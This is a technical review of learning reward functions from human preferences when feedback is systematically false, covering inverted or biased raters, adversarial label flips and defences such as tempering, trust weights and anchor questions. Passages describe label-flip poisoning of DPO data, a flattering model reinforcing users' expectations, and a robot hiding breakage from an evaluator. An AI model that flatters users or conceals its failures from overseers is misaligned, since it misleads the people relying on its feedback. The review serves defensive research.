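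The same problem arises with many features. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased teacher by replacing 20 random true weights w with w + μv, where v is a random vector of length 1 and μ sets the strength of the bias. The vector of true weights typically has a length of about 4.5, so μ = 1 tilts it by roughly 13 degrees. A teacher that followed the tilted weights exactly would answer about 7% of random comparisons falsely, and those false answers would all fit the same wrong weights.

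### Answers turned upside down

A passenger who inverts every answer is easier to catch, but only because the reward formula here assumes that everyone likes both speed and room. If the true weight is 0.6, this passenger denies that the weight is above 0.1 and says that it is above 0.9, and no truthful passenger could give both answers. The general model, R(A) = w · φ(A), allows negative weights. In that model, a person with weights w who inverts every answer gives exactly the same answers as a truthful person with weights −w. A machine that treated these answers as truthful would look for the behaviour the person likes least.

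Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, or policy, π = p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. For example, the person might be perfectly rational and have a reward function that rewards exactly what they do, or they might follow a fixed routine and want nothing.

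Inversion is one of these alternatives. Define the planner −p as the one that treats any reward the way p treats its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so a person who pursues R and a person who perversely works against −R behave identically. One might hope that the simpler explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs to a program makes it barely longer, so simplicity cannot decide between R and its opposite.

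Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds strong cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have inferred from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing or has a weaker hand. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, but they give her opposite reward functions. We could distinguish them by learning how she reached the decision or by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards, provided we already assume something about how she reasons.

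The observer in this proof knows what the person would do in every possible situation. A preference learner has only a sample of that behaviour, so the result still applies however well it chooses its questions.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

One objection is that the same argument would make physics hopeless, which nobody believes. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and absurd combinations also fit the events, such as a law that lists everything that happens. People also manage to work out what their friends want and what biases they have. Perhaps a designer needs only a few assumptions that nobody would dispute, such as that people mostly choose what they like.

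The comparison with physics does weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any sensible account of a person's biases and wants is more complex than the absurd ones. They support it with the complexity of human psychology and the long failure to find a simple account, but a sensible account could be very complex and still be the simplest one that fits. The argument about inversion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the negated account is about as simple as the true one, however simple or complex the true one is. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and want to find the smallest set of assumptions that would be enough. They suggest that people understand each other because of shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

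The undisputed assumption that people mostly choose what they like rules out the passenger who inverts every answer, but not the one who answers as if the weight were 0.4, because 80% of that passenger's answers to random questions are true. To rule out the second passenger, the designer would have to assume a limit on the size of the shift. If no passenger shifts by more than 0.05, the learner's final estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. If the designer assumes this limit and is wrong, the designer can't detect the mistake from the answers.

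Research on learning rewards from people's demonstrations gives the objection some support. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested several biases in different environments and found that the error in the learned reward consistently fell as the assumed human model got closer to the person's real behaviour. A roughly accurate model therefore tends to produce a roughly accurate reward, but the designer still needs a way to obtain that model.

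Systematic error has proved hard to learn from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gave the learner some of the true rewards, which should have made the biases much easier to identify. Learning the biases helped a little, but it required replacing an exact planner with a neural network, which lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Part of that result reflects the neural networks of 2019 and may not hold for newer ones.

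A smaller step is to assume the form of the model and fit only β. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), this worked about as well as an oracle (a comparison method with information that a real learner lacks) at some levels of a simulated bias. It did worse at levels where all the candidate reward functions fitted the biased behaviour about equally well. This is expected because β can represent how erratic a person is but not the direction of their bias.

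Even a learner that knows exactly what a person believes may be unable to tell from their answers what they value. Suppose a robot tidies a room and its owner can see the floor but not the inside of the cupboard. The robot has either put everything away carefully or thrown it all in and broken some of it, and the owner thinks the two equally likely. If careful tidying is worth 10 and breakage −2, the owner values the clear floor at 4. The owner would also value it at 4 if breakage were worth 10 and careful tidying −2, and would give the same answers to every comparison. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a similar case in which the learner knows what the evaluator sees and believes, but any behaviour is the best one under some reward function that fits the feedback.

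*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about people whose beliefs respond more to welcome news than to unwelcome news. From behaviour alone, a biased user in one environment looks the same as an unbiased user in another where the rewards are on a different scale. The paper proposes intervening in what the user experiences to tell the two apart.

Modest assumptions can therefore be enough, but they have to be true, and the answers can't confirm them. An anchor question is a comparison whose right answer the designer already knows. If its threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one anchor question can reveal systematic error that a million ordinary comparisons cannot.

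### Leanings that raters share

Measuring shared bias in real preference data presents the same difficulty, since the researcher needs an independent way to know which answer is right. One method is to compare two replies of equal quality that differ in some other way. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) did this with pairs of correct solutions from a reasoning model. In each pair, one solution went straight to the answer and the other backtracked, meaning that the model found a problem and changed its approach. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, consistently preferred the direct solutions under both sets of instructions tested.

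That preference is defensible, since both answers were right and the direct one was quicker to read. But backtracking is how a reasoning model recovers from its mistakes, so a reward function fitted to these choices would discourage backtracking on problems where the direct approach fails.

The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the direct solutions were also shorter. The judge may have disliked length, visible doubt or both. If length was the reason, the bias is the opposite of the usual worry that judges reward long replies, and a designer who corrected for a preference for long replies would make it worse. If doubt was the reason, the result is consistent with a preference for a confident tone. The judge was also an AI system, and people may choose differently.

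AI judges can have much cruder biases. Beaver-7B, for example, approved empty replies, and asking copies of it would presumably have produced the same verdict.

A preference for replies that agree with the user is harder to detect because it can reinforce itself. *From Observation to Intervention* describes a loop in which a flattering model confirms what a user already expects, so the user never sees the evidence that would correct the expectation. If the user's later choices become training data, they will be consistent with the earlier ones. The paper presents this as a mechanism, and neither it nor the backtracking experiment measures how often human raters pick a worse reply because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with them.

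Combining several AI judges doesn't remove a bias that comes from the training data. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict the preferences of simulated people from the judges' scores. They then replaced a growing share of those people with biased versions. The combined system handled some noise but had difficulty with systematic distortions.

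Some raters also gain from the outcome. A seller may rate products that compete with their own, and a company may pay for clicks. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives malicious users and fraudulent clicks as the reason theorists study flipped comparisons, but the theory does not establish how common such raters are in preference data. These raters need not contradict themselves. If one always favours the same seller, the learner will infer a consistent taste.

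### When some annotators lie and others don't

Having several annotators gives the learner something to compare. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this to deal with annotators who invert their answers. Their method gives each annotator k a trust value αₖ and models the choice between A and B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each annotator, except that αₖ can be negative. If αₖ is near zero, the annotator's answers have almost no effect on the learner's estimates. If it is negative, the learner treats each answer as evidence for the opposite answer. An annotator who reliably inverts their answers is as informative as one who reliably tells the truth, provided the sign of αₖ is known.

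The method learns the trust values and the reward together, so it also has the problem of the two minus signs. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every annotator. The first update then works like a vote, where the side with more annotators sets the direction, and later updates reinforce it.

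They tested this on simulated annotators who each compared 256 pairs. The table shows how often in 200 runs the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverting | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverting | 0% | 62.5% |

The 0% and 100% results both show that the learner follows the majority and has no other way to choose. In tests of every possible mixture of ten annotators, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered inverting ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. In simulated robot tasks with a reliable majority, it also led to better behaviour than PEBBLE or the filter in RIME.

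Annotators who lied less consistently did less damage, but their answers were also less useful. When the one dishonest annotator in four inverted only a quarter or half of their answers, the learner still found the right direction in every run. It gave that person a trust value near zero or slightly above, so it discounted their answers instead of reversing them.

Signed trust corrects for inverted answers but would do little about a shift. The passenger who answers as if 0.6 were 0.4 still gives the true answer to most random questions, so the method would probably learn to trust them. If most annotators shared that shift, the learned reward would also contain it.

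### What each lie costs

Theorists have worked out how much damage deliberate lies can do if their number is limited. The usual setting is the contextual dueling bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation (the context), offers two options and hears which one the person prefers. It has to perform well while it learns, so each round adds to its regret the amount by which the two options fall short of the best one:

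2R(best) − R(A) − R(B)

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add an adversary who sees both options and the true answer, and then decides whether to flip it. The adversary can do this at most C times. When the learner knows C, their algorithm keeps the total regret, up to constants and logarithmic factors, below

(d√T + dC) / κ

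where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. Over 10,000 rounds √T is 100, so 100 lies roughly double the bound and 1,000 lies multiply it by eleven. If a fixed share of all answers are lies, C grows as fast as T, and the bound no longer promises that the average regret per round will shrink.

The algorithm limits the influence of each answer by giving it the weight

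min{1, α / u}

where u is the learner's uncertainty about the comparison and α is a constant that shrinks as C grows. With α = 0.3, an answer counts for 0.3 if the uncertainty is 1, and counts in full once other answers have brought the uncertainty down to 0.3. A lie about something the learner knows little about would otherwise move its estimate the most.

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, because some cases force a regret that grows in the same way with C. For example, suppose a taxi service offers a fast trip that scores w and a roomy trip that scores 1 − w, and it knows that w is either 0.6 or 0.4. Whenever it offers both trips, the passenger says they prefer the roomy one. If up to 100 answers could be lies (C = 100) and the rest are true, the service needs 101 comparisons to be sure of w. If the passenger is truthful, w is 0.4, and each comparison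 adds 0.2 to the regret because the fast trip scores 0.2 less than the roomy one. The total regret is about 20, and it grows in proportion to C.

The service could save most of that by stopping early. But if w is really 0.6 and the answers were lies, it would keep offering only the roomy trip, losing 0.4 per round, or nearly 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. The extreme case is the passenger who always answers as if the weight were 0.4, because the number of lies then has no limit.

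In practice the learner doesn't know C, so Di and colleagues have the designer choose a tolerance. If the number of lies stays within it, the regret bound above holds with the tolerance in place of C, so a higher tolerance raises the bound even if nobody lies. If the number of lies exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer holds and regret can grow in proportion to T. A tolerance of about √T adds little to the bound, but an earlier result they cite shows that an algorithm cannot withstand many more lies than that and still have nearly the lowest possible regret on honest answers.

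These limits assume that the adversary sees the question before deciding whether to lie. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) studies a choice among a fixed set of options with a weaker adversary, who must choose which comparisons to corrupt before learning which one the algorithm will ask about. In that setting, the lies add regret proportional to C alone, without the factors d and 1/κ. The weaker adversary might describe someone who tampers with a database in advance, but a dishonest annotator reads the question before deciding whether to lie.

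The factor 1/κ reflects the damage from lies on easy questions. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the slope is 0.25 when the options are tied and about 0.018 when the reward gap is 4. For this model, Di and colleagues designed a second algorithm that removes κ from the part of the bound that grows with √T. They could not remove it from the part that grows with C, because an adversary can save the lies for comparisons with a wide gap, which honest people rarely get wrong.

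People who mean no harm and improve with practice may be as hard to learn from as an adversary. Cheng, Yao and colleagues assume that the error in a person's sense of value shrinks over time, in proportion to t^(ρ−1) at round t, so that the total error by round T is of order T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75, the error at round 10,000 is a tenth of what it was at the start, but the total is of order 1,000. They prove that regret must then grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. This is the same order as the limits for arbitrary lies with the same total. They call the match only a hint that the two are equally hard, because their setting has a continuous range of options and a curved reward function, and the limits for lies come from different settings.

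### Flipped labels in a fixed dataset

Developers of language models often train on comparisons collected earlier, so an attacker can see the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) design a defence for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They consider models that score each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping a label changes its contribution to each training step by an amount proportional to ‖ψ‖, the distance between the two replies' features. This amount stays the same throughout training and doesn't depend on which answer was given, so the developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false.

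The developer sets K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and removes the K comparisons with the greatest potential impact. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Unlike the filter in RIME, neither version is designed to identify which answers are false. Some flipped labels will remain, but they will have less influence.

Even in theory, trimming can loosen the limit on how far flipped answers shift a training step. In the main experiments, K was 48,000 out of 160,000 comparisons, or 30%. Without trimming, the flips can shift a step by at most 0.30 times the average impact of the 48,000 strongest comparisons. With trimming, the limit is 0.43 times the impact of the strongest remaining comparison, because the surviving flips are a larger share of a smaller dataset. Trimming therefore improves the limit only if the discarded comparisons were on average at least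 1.43 times as strong as the strongest one left. It also discards honest answers, a loss this calculation doesn't include.

Yang and colleagues used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each trained model was from one trained on the clean labels. When the flips fell on the comparisons with the greatest impact, which is the case the defence is designed for, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with soft trimming and 0.018 with full trimming. The gains were much smaller against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen behaviour. The best version, which combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, had a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

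The defence also depends on K. If the developer sets it too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if the attack is small, discarding good data can do more harm than the defence prevents. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. They aim to recover the model that the clean labels would have produced, so even a perfect defence would preserve any bias the honest annotators share.

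None of these experiments tested how a Bayesian learner that chooses its own questions handles a deliberate liar. Hosseini and colleagues come closest, but they fit the reward and the trust values by gradient descent, and their liars follow a fixed rule instead of choosing when to lie. Xie and colleagues' guarantee for their per-batch budget covers deliberate lies, but they tested it on random ones. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test, which is weak evidence that none exists.

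Such a learner may well do badly. Di and colleagues give less weight to answers about which the learner is uncertain, and Yang and colleagues discard the comparisons that could move the model furthest. A learner that uses information gain instead chooses questions whose answers it can't predict and, under the usual error models, gives those answers full weight. An annotator who wanted to mislead it would not have to guess which answers matter most, because the learner would keep requesting them.

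## Safeguards against systematic false feedback

Each method described so far leaves some kind of systematic error unaddressed, so a robust design needs several safeguards. The table lists the main options. Researchers have tested only some of them in preference learning, and the rest come from other fields.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Tested in preference learning? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
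| Tempered updates | Becoming certain too quickly | Yes, in simulation | Slower learning |
| Robust information gain | Questions that help only if the error model is right | Yes, in simulation | Heavy computation |
| Accuracy estimated per person | One unreliable person among reliable ones | Yes, in simulation | Several people must answer |
| Error budget per person | One person supplying most of the answers | No | Wastes honest answers |
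| Importance weights | Unrepresentative questions | No, borrowed from active learning | Most of the benefit of choosing questions |
| Audit questions | A wrong model that the chosen questions hide | No, borrowed from statistics | Dozens to thousands of extra answers |
| Anchor questions | A bias that everyone shares | No, borrowed from crowd labelling | Known answers are scarce |
| Tests of fit | Narrowing under a wrong model | No, borrowed from statistics | Some false alarms |

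### Updates that later answers can reverse

A soft update already lets the learner recover from a false answer. A tempered posterior makes recovery easier by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w)^α × p(w)

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the learner ignores the answer. Suppose the learner assumes a 10% error rate and uses α = 0.5. An answer that separates two weights then changes the odds between them by a factor of √9 = 3 instead of 9. Assuming a 25% error rate with α = 1 would have the same effect, because 0.75/0.25 is also 3.

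At a median question, a true answer now multiplies the density at the true weight by 1.5, and a false answer halves it. Offsetting a false answer takes 1.7 true ones, down from 2.7, and the true weight gains density as long as fewer than 37% of answers are false, up from 27%. But the learner learns more slowly if only 10% of answers are actually false, gaining about 0.43 bits per question instead of 0.53.

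Tempering does much less against a consistent bias. The hurried passenger has a true weight of 0.6 but answers as if it were 0.7. After 100 random questions, about ten answers favour 0.7 over 0.6, and with tempering they shift the odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, instead of 3.5 billion. After 200 questions, the tempered factor also reaches 3.5 billion. Tempering applies the same exponent to every weight's likelihood, so the same weight still has the highest likelihood. If all weights started equally likely, the learner's best estimate doesn't change. This is consistent with Sloman and colleagues' finding that assuming more noise reduces active learning bias mostly by making predictions vaguer.

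Hard cuts can also be reversible without probabilities. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (2024), Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues count how many answers each set of weights contradicts. They keep as plausible every set that contradicts at most k more answers than the best set does, and recount after each answer, so sets that drop out can return. The vote rule of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, deletes weights batch by batch.

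If a person errs independently on a share ρ of questions, and a rival set of weights disagrees with the true weights on K of the questions asked, the person's answers contradict the rival weights, on average, K(1 − 2ρ) more times than they contradict the true weights. With ρ = 0.1 and K = 10, the difference averages 8, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The method stops asking questions when one option is best under every plausible set of weights. A consistently biased person's answers do not contradict each other, so the method may stop early and recommend the wrong option.

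### Information gain over a range of error models

Tempering changes how the learner interprets answers but not which questions it asks. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* derives a rule for both from a game. The experimenter commits to a way of choosing questions. An imagined adversary then picks the true relationship between weights and answers, within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the assumed model, to make the answers as uninformative as possible. The best update against this adversary is the tempered posterior, with a smaller α for a larger permitted divergence.

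The matching score for a question is a robust version of information gain. When α is close to 1, it is approximately

gain − ½(1 − α) × variance of the gain

measured in natural logarithms. The rule therefore marks down questions whose information depends heavily on which answer comes back. For a question that divides the hypotheses evenly, with an assumed error rate of 10% and α = 0.5, the exact score is 0.32 bits, compared with an ordinary gain of 0.53.

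In that example, the adversary does best by choosing a person who errs 25% of the time. It gains nothing by choosing a person whose errors lean one way, because the game scores information as if the experimenter could interpret the answers correctly whatever the adversary chose, and a bias the experimenter knows about does no harm. The rule therefore protects against answers that are noisier than expected but does little against a hidden bias.

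The ranking of two questions can reverse depending on which errors the design guards against. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, vary the prior but treat the likelihood as certain. In their example, a doctor has two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients, while test B is wrong 18.4% of the time whether or not the patient has the condition. If half of patients have the condition, each test gives 0.31 bits. Go and Isaac argue that a cautious doctor should choose B, because the value of A depends more on the prior. But if the likelihood may also be wrong, the maximin score with α = 0.5 is 0.23 bits for A and 0.17 for B, so A looks safer.

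There is no accepted way to decide how wrong the model might be. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, lists the size of the permitted set of models as an open question. The maximin paper treats α as a subjective choice, much like a prior, and leaves adjusting it during data collection to future work. It does show that a good choice can reduce error, which fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.115 in a simulated A/B test whose results varied more than the model assumed.

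Barlas and colleagues tested a related method on preferences, using the same tempered likelihood both to weigh possible answers and to learn from them. Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2023), in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, had already designed experiments around updates of this general type, but used a separate model to predict the data. In the preference test, simulated people answered ten questions, each comparing two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. In one condition, each answer had a 40% chance of moving down the scale by at least 0.5, or to 0 if there wasn't room. The exponent was 0.6, and the table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs.

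| Update | Questions | Correct model | 40% of answers shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Information gain | 0.144 | 0.205 |
| Tempered | Robust information gain | 0.139 | 0.150 |
| Tempered | Information gain | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| Tempered | Random | 0.131 | 0.155 |

When answers were shifted, tempering with robust questions cut the error by about a quarter. Tempering with random questions did about as well, given standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02, while tempering with ordinary information gain helped little. Barlas and colleagues report no result for ordinary updates with random questions on this task, so some of the improvement may come from dropping information gain rather than from tempering. The shifts occurred at random and affected fewer than half the answers, which makes them easier to overcome than a person's fixed bias.

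The computation is too slow for live questioning. Ten questions took 134 minutes with the robust method, 123 minutes with ordinary information gain and 80 minutes with random questions. A poorly chosen exponent can also increase the error. In a simulated drug study with a correct model, an exponent of 0.2 raised it from 1.40 to 1.98. On other tasks, Barlas and colleagues did better with a loss that gives less weight to answers far from the prediction. That loss requires a likelihood that changes smoothly with the answer, so it can't handle a plain choice between A and B.

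### Counting people as well as answers

When several people answer for the same reward function, the learner can estimate how reliable each one is. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, originally for clinicians who assess the same patients. It starts with the majority answer to each question and estimates each person's error rate from how often they disagree with it. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving accurate people more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If one person errs 10% of the time and says A, and two people each err 40% of the time and say B, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favour of A.

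Liu and colleagues argue that variation between annotators calls for models with hidden variables of this kind. Hosseini and colleagues use signed trust values as such variables in preference learning. Both methods can discount a minority of annotators who err, but they treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

An error budget can also be applied to people instead of answers. Suppose five people answer ten questions whose thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.6, on behalf of a passenger whose true weight is 0.6. One person gives six of the answers, all as if the weight were 0.4, and the others truthfully answer one question each. With a budget of 20%, a weight must match eight of the ten answers if the budget applies to answers, or the answers of four of the five people if it applies to people. The true weight meets only the second requirement.

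| Weight | Answers that agree (8 needed) | People who agree (4 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 |

A 20% budget counted by answer rules out both weights, and raising it to 40% would keep 0.4 but still rule out the true weight. A 20% budget counted by person keeps the true weight and rules out 0.4. With longer questionnaires, a person should count as agreeing with a weight if it contradicts no more of their answers than ordinary mistakes would explain.

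A Bayesian learner can do something similar by tempering each person's answers separately. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the ten answers favour 0.4 by 9² = 81 to 1. If the learner raises the likelihood of one person's six answers to the power 1/6, they count as a single answer, and the odds become 9³ = 729 to 1 in favour of 0.6. However, if the frequent answerer is the honest one, the learner discards most of the information in their answers.

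A budget per person works only if honest people outnumber biased ones and each honest person answers a question that separates the truth from its rivals. The designer also has to decide who counts as a separate person. Ten copies of one AI judge should count as one source, and perhaps ten people trained with the same misleading instructions should too.

This approach cannot detect a bias that everyone shares, because the answers show only how people's shifts differ from one another. If all five people answer as if the weight were 0.4, all ten of their answers will support that weight, and the Dawid-Skene method would rate everyone as highly accurate.

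### Correcting for unrepresentative questions

Tang and colleagues prove a bound on prediction error that shows why unrepresentative questions are risky. Let C be the largest ratio, over all questions, between how often a question arises in use and how often the learner asks it. The bound multiplies the error of the best available model by C. C has no limit if the learner never asks about some kinds of choice that arise in use, but it can't exceed 5 if the learner picks one question in five at random from those that will arise.

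They turned this into a rule that favours informative questions that also make the whole set more representative. The rule also includes a term for questions where the learner's estimation error may offset the model's error. It had the lowest error in simulations of regression, locating sound sources and drug sampling. But in the last two it also selected the least representative questions of all the methods, so representativeness can't fully explain its low error. The rule also doesn't protect against false answers. In a regression test by Barlas and colleagues where 30% of observations were shifted, its error was 3.16, against 2.70 for ordinary information gain.

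Another approach is to let the learner choose freely and correct the imbalance afterwards. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give the mth of M questions, drawn from a pool of N, the importance weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that question. If all remaining questions were equally likely, v is 1. Otherwise, unlikely picks count for more, and the weighted average loss equals, in expectation, the average over the whole population of questions. This works only if every question has some chance of being picked. A learner that always asks the highest-scoring question can meet the condition by occasionally picking one at random.

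Suppose a learner asks 100 questions from a pool of 1,000. It picks the highest-scoring question 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. On the first question, the top choice gets a weight of 0.10 and any other question gets 4.6. By the last question, the weights are about 0.001 and 5. About 96% of the total weight falls on the 20 or so random questions, so the learner loses most of the benefit of choosing questions by score. A weaker preference for high-scoring questions would preserve more of that benefit.

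Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights can help simple models such as linear regression but can be ineffective or harmful when training neural networks. The bias from choosing the data can help a neural network by discouraging it from fitting its few examples too closely.

In the example of the faulty display, answers to random questions only narrowly favour the true weight of 0.6 over 0.45. The learner would need about 660 of them before the advantage was twice its standard deviation. Importance weights would therefore correct this error very slowly, and they would not help at all with the hurried passenger, whose answers to random questions also lead to 0.7.

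### Audit questions and anchor questions

An audit question is a random question that the learner keeps out of training and uses only to check its predictions. Suppose the learner expects to agree with the person a share p₀ of the time, and the real share is p₁. To detect the gap 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

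audit questions. The table assumes an expected agreement of 90%.

| Real agreement | Gap | Audit questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 20 |
| 80% | 10 points | 69 |
| 85% | 5 points | 253 |
| 88% | 2 points | 1,471 |

Answering 69 questions at three to five seconds each would take about four to six minutes. Detecting small gaps would take too many questions for one household user, but a company with many annotators could ask enough.

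High overall agreement can hide a serious problem. In the faulty display example, the learner's estimate of 0.45 contradicts only 9% of the passenger's answers to random questions, which is within the 10% error rate that the learner assumes. But the disagreements are clustered. Out of 100 audit questions, about nine have thresholds between 0.51 and 0.6, and the passenger's answers contradict the estimate on all of them. If slips were random, the chance of nine disagreements on those nine questions would be one in a billion. Checking where the disagreements fall therefore reveals the problem far sooner than importance weights would.

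Audit questions cannot expose a bias if the same biased person answers them. The passenger who answers as if 0.6 were 0.4 will agree with a learner that has settled on 0.4. After 69 audit questions without a disagreement, the designer could reasonably conclude that the passenger slips less than 10% of the time, but would have learned nothing about the shift from 0.6 to 0.4.

Anchor questions can expose systematic false feedback because the designer knows the right answers independently. Suppose an honest person gets 10% of anchor questions wrong through slips, and a shifted person gets 90% wrong when the threshold lies inside the affected range. If the designer asks five questions with thresholds in that range and flags anyone who gets three or more wrong, the test misjudges either kind of person less than 1% of the time. If the thresholds are random, only a fifth of them fall between 0.4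 and 0.6, and the designer needs about 30 questions for a test with the same error rates as in the audit table.

Anchors are hard to write because the designer must know the right answers. The easiest anchors have one option that is better in every respect, such as a trip that is both faster and roomier. They catch inattentive people and those who invert their answers, but the shifted passenger gets them right. To expose the shift, an anchor must involve a real trade-off, but its right answer then depends on how the passenger trades speed against room, which is what the designer is trying to learn.

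Anchors are most useful when they cover part of what the learner needs to know. For example, a passenger's past bookings might show how they trade speed against price. If their answers undervalue speed relative to price, they may also undervalue it relative to room, but the designer has to assume that the bias carries over. For language models, questions with checkable solutions can serve as anchors, but a rater who judges them correctly may still prefer a confident tone elsewhere. The designer should also mix anchors in with ordinary questions so that a dishonest rater can't recognise them.

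### When to stop narrowing

A learner will keep narrowing its hypotheses as long as it receives answers, even when no hypothesis fits them well. A simple test of fit counts the answers that the best hypothesis contradicts. In the example with five people, the best weight contradicts at least four answers if all ten thresholds are the same. With a 10% error rate, four or more false answers out of ten would occur only 1.3% of the time, so the designer should stop and investigate. A learner that runs this test after every batch needs a stricter limit, or it will eventually raise a false alarm.

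If most of the answers that contradict the model come from one person, the learner should estimate that person's error separately. If everyone contradicts the model on the same kind of question, the reward function may lack a feature, or the questions may be faulty. The designer can inspect the questions first and widen the hypothesis space if they are sound, because widening it first could hide a faulty display.

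Even when the fit is good, the learner should stop narrowing the remaining range once its width r is smaller than B, the largest shift that the checks so far cannot rule out. If the learner estimates the midpoint of the range, the error can be as large as B + r/2. With B = 0.2 and true answers to each question as asked, three questions reduce r to 0.125 and the bound to 0.26, but seven more reduce the bound only to about 0.20. The learner should use the remaining questions to reduce B by asking somebody else or by asking anchor questions.

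### A combined procedure

Nobody has tested the following combination as a whole, but each step addresses one of the failures above.

1. Before asking anything, list the people or other sources that can provide answers. Treat any that are likely to make the same mistakes as one source. For each source, write down a slip rate, the possible shifts and their probabilities, and set a limit on how many sources may be biased.
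2. Choose most questions by robust information gain about the weights alone, treating the shifts as unknown. Pick the rest at random, and record the probability of every choice in case importance weights are needed.
3. Use tempered updates that never delete a hypothesis, and cap the total influence of each source.
4. Mix in audit questions, and anchor questions where right answers are available. Keep both out of the ordinary update.
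5. After each batch, test the fit overall, by source and by type of question.
6. If one source stands out, model its errors separately. If one type of question stands out, inspect it and then consider widening the hypothesis space.
7. When the remaining range is narrower than the largest shift not yet ruled out, stop asking the same source and find another source or an anchor. If neither is available, report the wider range and let the machine act on that.

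In the earlier example, the passenger's true weight is 0.6, but they answer as if it were 0.4. Suppose all weights start equally likely, and the designer gives each source a 90% chance of no shift, a 5% chance of shifting down by 0.2 and a 5% chance of shifting up by 0.2. After many questions, the learner gives 90% probability to 0.4, 5% to 0.6 and 5% to 0.2. The answers to the audit questions match its predictions, and the fit is good.

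Under step 2, asking the passenger another question gives no information, because the answer can't distinguish between the three possibilities. Asking a second source whether the weight is above 0.5 gives about 0.09 bits, even with a 10% slip rate, so the learner asks somebody who often travels with the passenger.

The companion answers truthfully, as if the weight were 0.6. Either the passenger shifted down or the companion shifted up, and the designer considered these equally likely, so the learner gives each weight a probability of 50%. This is an improvement, because it had been confident in the wrong weight. A second companion also answers as if the weight were 0.6. For 0.4 to be right, both companions would have to have shifted up, so the probability of 0.6 rises to 95%.

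This takes about 93 questions, compared with six or seven for a single passenger and an ordinary soft update. With the exponent of 0.5 and a 10% slip rate, narrowing the range to a tenth of its size takes roughly eight answers per source, or 24 for all three. The other 69 are audit questions.

The outcome also depends on the companions being right. Suppose the passenger has convinced both companions that lateness doesn't matter. All three then answer as if the weight were 0.4, and the learner gives that weight a probability of more than 99.9%. If the designer had allowed a 2% chance that everyone shares a downward shift, the weight 0.6 would keep a probability of about 3%, and further answers from these three people would not change that probability.

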